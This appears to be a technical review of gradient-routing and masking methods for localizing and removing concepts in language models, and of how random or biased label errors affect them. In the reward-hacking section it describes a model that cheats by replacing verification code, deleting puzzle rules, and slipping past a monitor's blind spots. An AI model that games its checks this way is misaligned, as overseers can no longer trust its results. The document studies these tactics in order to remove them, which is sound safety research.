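Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish, then treated part of the Spanish text as unlabelled. To measure how much the other weights learned from this text, they compared the ablated model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but after ablation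 it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. They call the ratio of these two numbers *leakage*, here about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Leaving the labelled Spanish out of training has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model still learns normally from the unlabelled Spanish.

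This is strong evidence that gradient masking tolerates missing labels, at least for a concept as distinct as Spanish. Almost any sentence is enough to identify Spanish, and the missing labels were not concentrated in one kind of Spanish story. With a concept like lying, the examples that labellers miss may differ much more from the ones they label.

The evidence that absorption causes this tolerance is weaker. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels and measured how much new stories would change its weights without masking. Spanish stories changed the reserved weights much more than English ones, as absorption predicts. But they changed the ordinary weights almost as much as English stories did, which fits badly with the third step. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. In exploratory tests on small tasks, Ward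 and colleagues did not find the same clear separation, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

Shilov and colleagues introduced wrong labels by varying the share of Spanish text that went into the forget pool (the true positive rate) and the share of English text that wrongly joined it (the false positive rate). Masking removed more Spanish than filtering at most settings where the true positive rate was below 100%, and its advantage was greatest when that rate was between 40% and 80%. Masking also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did at most settings, although this gap narrowed as the labels got worse.

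The false positives in this test resemble the mislabelled pancake recipe. They were a random selection of English stories, so the ordinary weights could learn the same things from the rest of the English text. If the classifier had instead put every story about a dog into the forget pool, only the reserved weights would have learned from dog stories, and ablating them would probably have removed much of what the model knew about dogs.

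### Biology and its neighbours

Shilov and colleagues also used labels with natural errors. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Each article had one label, so a passage about cells in an article on medicine was not labeled as biology. These missing labels are feature-dependent because whether a passage about cells is labeled as biology depends on the topic of the rest of the article.

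They compared masking to a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives their results after ablation as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same performance with 38% less training computation.

| Test articles | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
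|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the saved training steps on the remaining articles.

The 38% matters most to a developer who worries about proxies. The weak filter's 7% is roughly what a model loses on neighbouring subjects when it sees no biology articles but reads everything else. Masking also kept the medicine articles in training, yet the loss was far larger, and only about 5 points of the 38 seem to come from a general slowdown. Shilov and colleagues count the result as a success because, on their reading, the model absorbed the unlabelled biology inside medicine articles and kept much of the rest, whereas the strict filter removed both.

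That may be right, but the reserved weights could also have learned medicine itself because it resembles biology. An average over whole medicine articles cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would compare passages about hospital funding, which are medical but not biological, with passages about enzymes. If masking harmed only the enzyme passages, the 38% would reflect good coverage of biology. If it also harmed the funding passages, the reserved weights would hold a broader concept than the developers intended. The same classifier assigned both the training labels and the topics of the test articles, so the test could miss a consistent bias in the classifier.

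The 99% also does not show that biology was stored in the reserved location. The model already had an 85% penalty on biology before ablation. It had never learned most of the subject, so ablation could not have removed it. Shilov and colleagues then tried a looser setting, with more reserved neurons and some weights that all the text could update. The biology penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% after it. This is much better evidence of localization, because the model could do most of the biology until it lost the reserved weights.

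### Separate modules for separate subjects

A company may want to place several concepts in a model and switch them on for different users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built a model for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM). An ordinary core handles all text, and each sensitive subject has a small module. Text about virology runs through the core and the virology module. In training, this text always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiments). A vetted laboratory could then use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else used it with the module off.

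Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With a module off, the model was about as poor at that subject as a model that had never trained on the labelled text. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, although the team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

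The labels in these runs were correct, and Roland and colleagues tried to rule out one obvious proxy, academic style. Much of the sensitive text came from scientific papers, so a module might have learned their style instead of their subject. The core data therefore included general papers from the same preprint archive as the cybersecurity text, processed in the same way. These papers are dissociating examples, with the style of the labelled text but not its subject. They are a weaker control for virology, because the virology papers came from a separate biomedical archive. General papers help a module distinguish virology from scientific writing, but not necessarily from biomedical writing.

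In a separate test at 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. The core and all four modules processed the unlabelled text and learned from it. With GRAM's modules off, the model predicted the sensitive subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The figure was 85% both for filtering and for a method that trained an add-on for each subject after filtering. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 96% against 99% for filtering.

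This result from half the labels is useful, but it does not show that each subject reached its own module, because Roland and colleagues switched off all four modules together. The score would have been just as good if the cybersecurity module had absorbed the unlabelled virology. In a post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues conclude that the unrelated modules learn far less than the relevant one, but the drop they cite came from deleting all the modules at once. They attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption, which they have not yet investigated directly. They also leave the case where label errors "aren't random and independent from the data" for future research.

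### Missing labels that follow a pattern

Ward and colleagues took up part of that question three months later. They worked with models that had already finished pretraining, which limits gradient masks because they control where new learning goes but do not move what a model already knows. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that a pretrained model given masking alone scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the reserved parts were removed. Ward and colleagues avoided most of this problem by targeting behaviour that emerged largely during the later training.

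The behaviour was *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. An 8-billion-parameter model solved number puzzles and returned both a solution and a program to check it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that it use each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every replaced check but neither of the other two cheats. When Ward and colleagues penalized the flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the check but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. When they instead used the flags to route gradients to reserved weights and then ablated those weights, all three kinds of cheating fell nearly to zero.

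The puzzle result is weaker evidence for absorption than it looks, because there was little unlabelled cheating to absorb. The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never became common during routed training, probably because the model was already earning full reward from the kind the monitor caught. Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model are more informative. In some of them, the model used both caught and missed forms of cheating throughout training, and ablation suppressed both. Some training steps also turned off the reserved weights and penalised flagged answers, but penalties alone had pushed the model towards the missed forms.

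Labels that cover only one form of a behaviour can therefore be enough to place the other forms too. How far this extends probably depends on what the forms have in common. In the task with padded answers, "actually" and "indeed" have similar functions in a sentence and earn the same reward. A forged invoice and a misleading silence have less in common, though both are deceptive. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if what the reserved weights learn from caught cheating does not generalise to uncaught cheating. They also chose monitors with simple blind spots and did not test a language model as the monitor.

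In their largest experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters and labelled a random 20% of the cheating examples. The resulting model never cheated on 99 test tasks, even when instructed to. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of the tasks under the same instructions. Ward and colleagues note that a developer may not want a model that ignores such instructions. The method may have removed the ability to cheat on request as well as the habit of cheating, although this was a single training run.

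### The kind of error that remains untested

Sorting these experiments by the kind of error leaves one gap.

| | Errors at random | Errors that follow a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | Tree stories (Cloud and colleagues), Spanish (Shilov and colleagues), four sensitive subjects (Roland and colleagues) | Cheating that a monitor cannot detect (Ward and colleagues), biology inside other Wikipedia articles (Shilov and colleagues) |
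| Wrong labels | English stories in the Spanish pool (Shilov and colleagues) | None of these experiments |

The empty cell matters because none of the three steps of absorption requires correct labels. Suppose the company's labeller marks angry but truthful messages as deceptive and overlooks friendly lies. The reserved weights first learn features that help predict angry text. Those features then reduce the model's errors on unlabelled angry text, so the ordinary weights learn less about anger. The friendly lies can still train the ordinary weights. Ablating the reserved weights would therefore remove much of the model's ability to write angry messages but leave most of its ability to deceive in a friendly tone.

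This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, and no experiment described here has tested it. If it is correct, absorption makes up for missing labels when the labelled core is right but spreads the mistake when the core is wrong. A good retain pool might limit that spread, because angry truths in the pool would teach the ordinary weights about anger. In their test with wrong labels, Shilov and colleagues always had a good retain pool of text they knew to be English. A labeller who judges by tone would put friendly lies in the pool instead of angry truths.

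## When do random label errors leave the intended concept in place?

Most of the deliberate label errors in these experiments were random, and statisticians understand such errors well. In the *class-conditional noise* model, a labeller omits the label from an example that has the concept with fixed probability ρ₊, and adds it to an example that lacks the concept with fixed probability ρ₋. Nothing else about the example affects either probability.

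Let η(x) be the probability that an example with features x has the concept. It is close to 1 for a blatant lie and somewhere in the middle for an ambiguous message. A label can arise in two ways. Either the example has the concept and the labeller catches it, which has probability (1 − ρ₊)η(x), or the example lacks the concept and the labeller marks it by mistake, which has probability ρ₋(1 − η(x)). Adding these gives η̃(x), the labelling rate:

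η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋

Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues used this relation in 2013, and *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) extended it to other kinds of corruption. The relation is a straight line that slopes upward as long as ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1, so the examples most likely to have the concept are also the most likely to receive a label. Suppose the company's labeller misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. A message with a 90% chance of being a lie then has a 72% chance of receiving a label, and one with a 10% chance of being a lie has a 9% chance.

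If the two rates add up to exactly 1, the line is flat and the labels carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the order reverses. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) produced a ten-class version of this reversal by training a small network on handwritten digits whose labels were all wrong. The network classified only 0.5% of new images correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned from the labels which answer to avoid.

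Random errors also leave comparisons between detectors intact. The 0.5-to-1 score for deception probes is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Menon and colleagues proved that a score measured against noisy labels is related to the true score by

measured score = (1 − α − β) × true score + (α + β)/2

where α is the share of labelled examples that lack the concept and β is the share of unlabelled examples that have it. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.01, a detector whose true score is 0.95 appears to score 0.86, and a perfect one appears to score 0.90. A company choosing among 60 candidate networks would underestimate all of them, but with enough test examples it would still pick the best one. It loses that guarantee if the errors follow hostility.

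A training method may still fail to recover the order that the labels preserve. Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that there are datasets on which standard linear classifiers do no better than guessing once any fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. The usual losses charge more and more for an example the further it lies on the wrong side, with little credit for being far on the right side, so a few extreme mislabelled examples can dominate. As a remedy, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed a loss of 1 − s for a positive label and 1 + s for a negative one, where s is the classifier's score. If a labeller flips a share ρ of the labels, the expected loss on a positive example becomes

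(1 − ρ)(1 − s) + ρ(1 + s) = 1 − (1 − 2ρ)s

The random label flips only make the slope of the linear loss shallower. Up to scaling and shifting, the linear loss is the only convex loss that keeps all classifiers in the same order under these flips.

The anchor loss, 1 − ẑ·v, has the same form as their loss for a positive label. This is encouraging, but their proof does not cover anchoring. It applies to a classifier that changes while the examples stay fixed, whereas anchoring moves the examples and fixes v. Anchoring also has no matching 1 + ẑ·v term for examples without the concept.

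### A shorter signal in the same direction

The effect on anchoring is easier to see from averages, since the anchor loss depends only on the number of labelled examples and their average activation. Call the average activation of examples with the concept μ_C and the average of all other examples μ_notC. The *base rate* p is the share of all training examples that have the concept, and the *label precision* π is the share of labelled examples that have it. If the errors are random, the correctly labelled examples are typical of the concept and the mislabelled ones are typical of everything else. The two averages are then

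labelled average = πμ_C + (1 − π)μ_notC

overall average = pμ_C + (1 − p)μ_notC

and subtracting the second from the first gives

(π − p)(μ_C − μ_notC)

The second bracket is the direction from ordinary text to the concept, and it does not depend on the labeller. Label errors affect only the multiplier, so they shorten the signal without changing its direction as long as the multiplier is positive. This holds whenever π > p, or equivalently ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1.

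Precision can be low even when the labeller seems careful, because most text lacks the concept. If 1% of messages are deceptive, a labeller who misses 20% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages has a precision of only 45%. To reach 80%, the labeller could wrongly flag at most about 0.2% of honest messages. Labels missing at random do not lower precision and only reduce the number of labels.

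Experiments on *steering* test this prediction in language models. Steering changes a trained model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Researchers usually compute this vector the same way as the simplest probe, by subtracting the average activations on responses without a behaviour, such as seeking power, from the average on responses with it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples used to compute such vectors in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, covering six behaviours with 800 pairs of responses each.

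In one test, they swapped the labels within some of the pairs. By the same arithmetic as above, swapping a share ε should multiply the vector by 1 − 2ε, leaving 60% of its length at ε = 0.2 and 20% at ε = 0.4. The vector shrank by roughly this much and barely turned. For most behaviours, steering weakened substantially once more than 20% of the pairs were wrong. Anderson and colleagues point out that readjusting the steering strength would avoid almost all of this damage. Replacing responses with strings of random characters did less harm, and again mainly shortened the vector.

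They also repeated the swapping test with about ten times as many pairs. The results varied less between runs, but the damage was about the same, as expected if the multiplier depends on precision and not on the number of labels. Giving less weight to activations far from the centre when averaging recovered most of the lost performance, except when 40% of the pairs were wrong. But when the bad examples all came from a second behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour.

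These results support the averaging argument for fixed activations, but they do not show what happens when the same errors shape a network during training. A developer who uses anchoring could compensate for a shorter signal by raising λ, the penalty weight, but this would also strengthen any accidental pattern in a small set of labels.

### The cost of having few labels

The averages above assume unlimited labels. With only a few, the labelled examples share some features by chance, which adds error to the average.

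A simplified linear model gives a sense of the size. Suppose the features entering the reserved layer are fixed, and training only rotates them until the difference between the labelled average and the overall average lies along v. Any error in that difference then ends up at the reserved direction as well. Let d be the number of dimensions, n the number of labelled examples, σ the standard deviation of the features in each dimension within either group, and Δ the distance between μ_C and μ_notC. The average of n independent examples is off by about σ/√n in each dimension. Over d dimensions these errors combine, by Pythagoras, to a length of about σ√(d/n), almost all of it at right angles to the concept. The true signal has length (π − p)Δ. The angle θ between the direction that training finds and the correct one is therefore given by

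tan θ ≈ σ√(d/n) / ((π − p)Δ)

This example uses d = 1,000, σ = 1, Δ = 10 and p = 0.01, and starts with 83 labels, the average number in Fraser and Wielopolski's colour runs.

| Labels | Precision 1.0 | Precision 0.8 | Precision 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 19° | 24° | 50° |
| 1,000 | 6° | 7° | 19° |
| 10,000 | 2° | 2° | 6° |

With 83 labels, correcting every mistake in a set with 80% precision would reduce the angle only from 24° to 19°. Collecting 1,000 labels of the same quality would reduce it to 7°. However, offsetting low precision takes many more labels, because the formula depends only on the square root of their number. At 30% precision, the company would need about 620 labels to do as well as with 83 at 80%.

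Whether an angle of 24° is acceptable depends on whether the company wants to monitor deception or remove it. The two groups are Δ cos θ apart along the tilted direction. Even at 50° this is 6.4 standard deviations, so a monitor would separate lies from honest messages almost perfectly. Suppression removes only the difference along the tilted direction and leaves a gap of Δ sin θ. At 24° this gap is 4 standard deviations, enough for later layers to tell the groups apart easily. At 7° it is 1.3 standard deviations. In this model, 83 labels are therefore plenty for monitoring deception but far too few for removing it.

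The colour experiments could not show how error grows with the number of latent dimensions, because their networks had only four or five. Other things being equal, the error from 83 labels is about 16 times as large in 1,000 dimensions as in four.

A trained network differs from the model in several ways, some of which help. Its features are not fixed, and training on the prediction loss may already have concentrated the concept in a few dimensions, which would make the effective d much smaller than the length of the activation. But real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so chance errors lean towards the directions with the most variation, which may correspond to topic or style. The formula also counts independent examples, and a thousand emails from one scam campaign share their wording, so they may count as only a handful. The model also gives the concept a single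 direction, but a concept like deception may consist of several.

Researchers can measure the main quantity in the formula. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a signal-to-noise ratio for activations as the squared distance between two groups' averages, divided by their total variance. In the simplified model this equals Δ²/(2σ²d), or 0.05 for the numbers above. A company could estimate this ratio on an earlier model and use it to work out roughly how many labels it needs.

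*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors computed from 15 to 150 pairs of responses with a reference vector computed from 500. As the formula predicts, the vectors generally moved closer to the reference as the sample grew. The speed differed considerably between datasets, so no single number of labels will be enough for every concept. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so their vectors look more accurate than vectors from independent samples would.

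### When nobody labels the negatives

The company's labeller marks only deceptive messages but misses some, so the unlabelled messages include some lies. Statisticians call this *positive and unlabelled* data, and it corresponds to ρ₋ = 0 in the noise model.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes an example of the problem from biology. A specialised database listed 2,453 records of proteins involved in moving substances across cell membranes, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that are not involved. A simple method would treat 4,906 other records as negatives, though a manual search had found that 348 of them belonged in the database.

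Their solution depends on one assumption, that every positive example has the same probability c of receiving a label. The labelling rate is then

η̃(x) = c × η(x)

A classifier trained to tell labelled from unlabelled examples therefore ranks examples exactly as a classifier for the concept would, and dividing its output by c gives the correct probability. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples held back from training. In an artificial test where c was 0.2, their estimate from 20 such examples was 0.193.

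Leaving out the division can make a good classifier look useless. In the colour experiments, pure red received its label 8% of the time. A classifier that predicted those labels perfectly would never give pure red a score above 0.08, so an alarm set at 0.5 would never go off. A developer should therefore choose the alarm level for a reserved location using a separate set of carefully checked examples, even if the training labels had only random gaps.

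The repulsive terms in anchoring also push unlabelled positives off the reserved axis, along with everything else. If labels are missing at random, all positives receive the same mixture of pull and push on average, and the developer can restore the balance by adjusting the terms' weights.

The assumption that c is constant is often false. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes most positive and unlabelled data as subject to selection bias, since people may label the examples that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. This bias is harmless if the labeller catches a larger share of the more certain lies, because c then rises with η(x) and their product still puts the examples in the right order. The colour labels were like this, since redder colours received labels more often. The order may be wrong if lies are obvious to the labeller for some other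 reason, such as an angry tone.

According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing methods for data with a biased choice of positives either require an estimate of each example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. A company that could estimate how that chance depends on tone would already know a good deal about its proxy.

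### Why networks learn the pattern before the mistakes

Unlike the linear model, a large network can memorize individual examples. It could learn the concept from the correct labels and also memorize each mistake, such as a pancake recipe mislabeled as deceptive. Networks usually learn the shared pattern first. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) showed that image classifiers learned simple patterns common to many examples before they memorized the rest.

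The usual explanation, given in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), is that the gradients of isolated mistakes largely cancel. Suppose 80 of the company's 100 labels are correct and 20 fall on unrelated honest messages. If each correct example contributes one unit of gradient in a shared direction, they add up to 80. The 20 mistakes also contribute one unit each, but in unrelated directions, so they add up to only about √20, or 4.5. Early in training, the gradient therefore points mostly toward the intended concept. Once the network fits the correct examples, their gradients shrink, and the mistakes account for most of what is left to learn.

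*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a simple network trained on artificial images goes through these two stages. Each image has one patch that indicates its true class and another filled with random noise, and its label is wrong with a probability that depends only on its true class. At the end of the first stage, the network assigns even the mislabelled images to their true classes. In the second stage, it uses the noise patches to memorize some of the wrong labels and becomes less accurate on new images.

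Baygorrea and Gomes measured the same sequence on handwritten digits. In one set of runs, they replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong digits chosen at random. After five passes through the data, the network gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. After 200 passes, it gave the wrong label for 98% of them, and its accuracy on new images had fallen from a peak of 97% to 66%. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the network gave the true digit for 83% of the mislabelled images after five passes.

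Networks would tolerate fewer random errors in deception labels than that last figure suggests. With ten digits and 80% random errors, the correct label is still the most common one for each digit, appearing on 20% of its images, while each wrong label appears on only about 9%. When the only labels are "honest" and "deceptive", every error gives a message the opposite label, so an 80% error rate in both categories would reverse the meaning of the labels.

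A network can memorize a wrong label without losing the concept. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with random wrong answers in 5% of the examples. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, and it started to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, in about half of those cases, they could read the correct digit from the model's second layer, before the last layers replaced it with the memorized one. A concept placed at a reserved location in the middle of a network might survive in the same way, although these experiments put errors in the answers the model was trained to give, not in labels used to place a concept.

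The order of learning also depends on how developers train the network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition that wraps around like hours on a clock, computing each update from the whole training set. At the very start, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, as did networks trained on handwritten digits. The addition networks still learned the rule. With 80% of the labels wrong, Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect accuracy on new sums by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. Language models, like Baygorrea and Gomes's network, train on small batches, so the usual order, with correct labels learned first, is the better guide for them.

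None of this protects against mistakes that resemble one another. If the 20 wrong labels all fall on angry but truthful messages, their gradients share a direction and add up to nearly 20 along it, instead of 4.5 for random mistakes. Baygorrea and Gomes gave 40% of the images of each digit the label of the next digit, so that many 3s were labelled as 4s. After one pass through the data, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% when the wrong digits were random. It made the same mistake about as often on correctly labelled images of the same digits, so it had not memorized the mislabelled ones. It had learned the pattern of mistakes along with the digits, and stopping the training before memorization began would not have prevented that.

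## When do label errors move the location to a proxy?

Label errors favour a proxy when the chance of a label depends on the proxy as well as on the concept. This can happen even if every label given is correct. For example, the company's labeller might mark only lies but notice hostile lies more readily than friendly ones, so the chance of a label depends on hostility as well as on lying.

### Correct labels that misrepresent the concept

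As before, let η(x) be the probability that a passage with features x is deceptive. Let e(x) be the labelling rate among deceptive passages with those features, which statisticians call the *propensity score*. This labeller never marks an honest passage, so the false-alarm term in the earlier formula disappears:

P(label | x) = e(x) × η(x)

If e(x) is a constant c, the formula reduces to Elkan and Noto's, and the labels rank passages correctly. If e(x) rises with hostility, hostile passages receive more labels than friendly ones that are equally likely to be deceptive.

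Bayes' rule shows what the labelled passages will look like. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves that

P(x | label) = (e(x)/c) × P(x | deceptive)

where c is now the average labelling rate over all deceptive passages. Suppose there are 1,000 deceptive passages, of which 800 are hostile and 200 friendly, and the labeller catches 10% of the hostile ones and 1% of the friendly ones. That gives 80 hostile labels and 2 friendly ones, so c is 8.2%. Hostile passages make up 80% of the lies but 98% of the labels, and every label is correct.

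Selective labelling is common outside AI too. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) points out that whether people click on an advert depends partly on where it appears on the page, and whether sick people see a doctor depends partly on their income. Labelling text by its source, as Fraser and Wielopolski suggest for language models, is an extreme case. With a single archive of scam emails, e(x) is 1 for lies in the archive and 0 for all other lies.

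The company cannot work out e(x) from the labels alone. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026), which is about predicting patients' outcomes from incomplete records, explains why. The two functions appear only as a product, so swapping them leaves the fit unchanged. Labels on hostile lies could equally come from someone who looks for deception and notices it mainly when it is hostile, or from someone who looks for hostility and notices it mainly when it is deceptive.

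Outside knowledge can help distinguish the intended concept from the proxy. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* shows that learning becomes possible if e(x) depends on only some of the features that the classifier uses. If the company knew that tone alone affected the labeller's attention, and knew both labelling rates, it could count each labelled passage 1/e(x) times. The 80 labelled hostile lies would count 10 times each and the 2 labelled friendly ones 100 times each, which restores the true numbers of 800 and 200. But the model would still have only two labelled passages from which to learn about friendly lies.

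### Two labellers with the same precision

Most labellers also mark some honest passages. If f(x) is the chance that an honest passage with features x receives a label, the full formula is

P(label | x) = e(x)η(x) + f(x)(1 − η(x))

With random errors, e and f are both constant. The harder case is a labeller whose e and f both rise with hostility. The table compares such a labeller, A, with a labeller B who makes the same number of mistakes at random. B's figures are averages, so some are fractions.

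| Passages | Number | A's labels | B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and hostile | 800 | 80 | 65.6 |
| Deceptive only | 200 | 2 | 16.4 |
| Hostile only | 4,000 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 95,000 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Total | 100,000 | 102 | 102 |
| Precision | | 80% | 80% |
| Rise in deception | | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Rise in hostility | | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The last two rows give each property's share of the labelled passages minus its share of all passages. For example, deception is present in 80.4% of A's labelled passages and 1% of all passages, a difference of 0.79.

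These rises matter because the anchor loss depends on the average labelled activation. Suppose deception and hostility each shift an activation by the same distance, in perpendicular directions. For A, the difference between the labelled average and the overall average is then 50° from the deception direction and only 40° from the hostility direction. For B, it is 37° from deception and 53° from hostility.

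If training aligns that difference with v, as in the linear model of the previous section, the two labellers produce monitors that rank passages differently. With A's labels, an angry truth scores higher than a friendly lie (0.76 versus 0.65). With B's, the friendly lie scores higher (0.80 versus 0.60).

Precision doesn't show this difference because it is the share of labels on deceptive passages, which is 82 out of 102 for both labellers. The other usual measures don't show it either, since both labellers catch 8.2% of the lies and wrongly mark 20 of the 99,000 honest passages. Someone who checked all of A's labels might notice that every wrongly marked passage was hostile. But the 198 friendly lies A missed would be harder to find, because they are scattered among 99,898 unlabelled passages, about one in every 500.

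B's labels still correlate with hostility because most lies in this population are hostile, while only 4% of honest passages are. Perfect labels on the same passages would raise deception by 0.99 and hostility by 0.75, the same ratio as B's, so they would produce the same 37° tilt. The tilt therefore comes from the data, and B's random errors only shorten the signal.

A's extra tilt comes from both missed lies and false alarms. Removing the 20 false alarms would reduce the angle from 50° to 43°. Keeping them but spreading the 82 correct labels evenly over all the lies would reduce it to 45°. Adding more labels of the same kind would not change the angle.

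High precision does not guarantee a better direction either. If A had made only six false alarms, all on angry truths, its precision would be 93%, but hostility would still rise slightly more than deception. B's labels would give the same 37° angle even at 30% precision, if there were enough of them to average out chance errors.

When there are no false alarms, a proxy can rise more than the concept only if it is rarer. Deception then goes from 1% of all passages to 100% of labelled ones, a rise of 0.99. Hostility is present in 4.8% of all passages, so it can rise by at most 0.952. A feature that appeared in every labelled lie but in only 0.1% of all passages, such as the layout of one scam archive, would rise by 0.999. These differences are small enough that a network's bias toward simple features could easily decide the outcome.

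The same labels can also favour different properties under different training methods. A classifier trained to predict A's labels estimates the labelling rate for each kind of passage. That rate is 1% for friendly lies and 0.5% for angry truths, so with enough data the classifier would rank friendly lies higher. The anchor instead adds up labelled examples, and A marked ten times as many angry truths as friendly lies. Gradient routing also trains the reserved weights on each labelled text, so it is probably sensitive to the same imbalance.

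### Classifiers that learned the labelling rule

In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) ran an experiment much like the comparison between A and B. They labelled news articles, forum posts and film reviews using *seed words*. For example, a post containing "mac" or "windows" was labelled "computer". Across six datasets, between 11% and 32% of the labels were wrong, and the errors depended on which seed words a text contained. One post labelled "computer" was about optional extras for cars, including power windows. Another, labelled "science" because it contained "circuit", was about a circuit judge's order restricting protests at an abortion clinic.

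For comparison, Dong and colleagues took the same documents with their true labels and flipped some at random, matching the seed-word labels in overall error rate, error rate per class and how often each class was mistaken for each other class. They then trained a classifier on each set of labels and used its confidence to select the labels most likely to be correct. This worked well with the random errors. With the seed-word labels, the classifier was often confident simply because a document contained a seed word, so its confidence was a poor guide to which labels were correct.

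Deleting the seed words from the documents before training largely fixed the problem. On forum posts sorted into five broad topics, a classifier trained on all the seed-word labels was 80.1% accurate. Training on the half of the labels that looked most reliable after deletion raised accuracy to 86.4%, compared with 90.6% for a classifier trained on only the correct labels.

Deleting about nine in ten words at random also helped, usually because it removed the seed word too. When Dong and colleagues kept the seed words and deleted other words at random, performance was much worse, even though each document had only one or two more words. This is good evidence that the seed words caused much of the problem.

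These results are for classifiers' predictions, and Dong and colleagues did not examine where the networks represented the seed words. Still, the results show that two sets of labels with the same error rates can teach a network different things. They are also directly relevant to keyword filters like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for hazardous biology, because the words that produce the labels remain in the training text.

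A bias towards hostility would be harder to remove, because no short list of words captures it. Dong and colleagues also tried random deletion on labels produced by comparing the overall meaning of a text with the meaning of each category. They saw no significant improvement, and suspect this was because those labels did not come from seed words.

### When several rules share a bias

A company might hope that several imperfect labellers would correct one another's mistakes. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to do this with simple programs called *labelling functions*. Each program labels the examples its rule covers and abstains on the rest. For deception, one program might flag messages that ask for a password, and another might check the sender against a list of known fraudsters. Without using any true labels, a statistical model then estimates how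 reliable each program is and combines their labels to train a final classifier.

In the basic model, each program has a fixed chance α of being right when it votes, and the programs' votes are independent once the true class is known. These assumptions make it possible to estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose two programs always vote and the two classes are equally common. The programs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

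P(agree) = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

which rearranges to

2P(agree) − 1 = (2α₁ − 1)(2α₂ − 1)

Three programs form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees 68% of the time and the programs are better than chance, each program must be 80% accurate.

Now suppose all three programs respond to hostile wording. Each judges the tone correctly 95% of the time, and tone matches deception in 70% of the messages. Every pair then agrees 90.5% of the time, so the model estimates that each program is 95% accurate, but each is only 68% accurate at detecting deception.

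The calculation correctly measures how well the programs detect hostility. Their votes are independent once the tone is known, so the model fits the votes perfectly with hostility in place of the true class. The company could not discover the mistake by checking the fit, and adding a fourth program that responds to tone would only make the result look more certain.

Ratner and colleagues' proof that their method works assumes that the statistical model correctly describes how the votes relate to the true class, which is false in this example. It also assumes that, once the votes are known, an item's other features carry no further information about its class. Labeller A's work would violate that assumption too, because among the passages A left unmarked, 15% of the hostile ones are deceptive, compared with 0.2% of the friendly ones.

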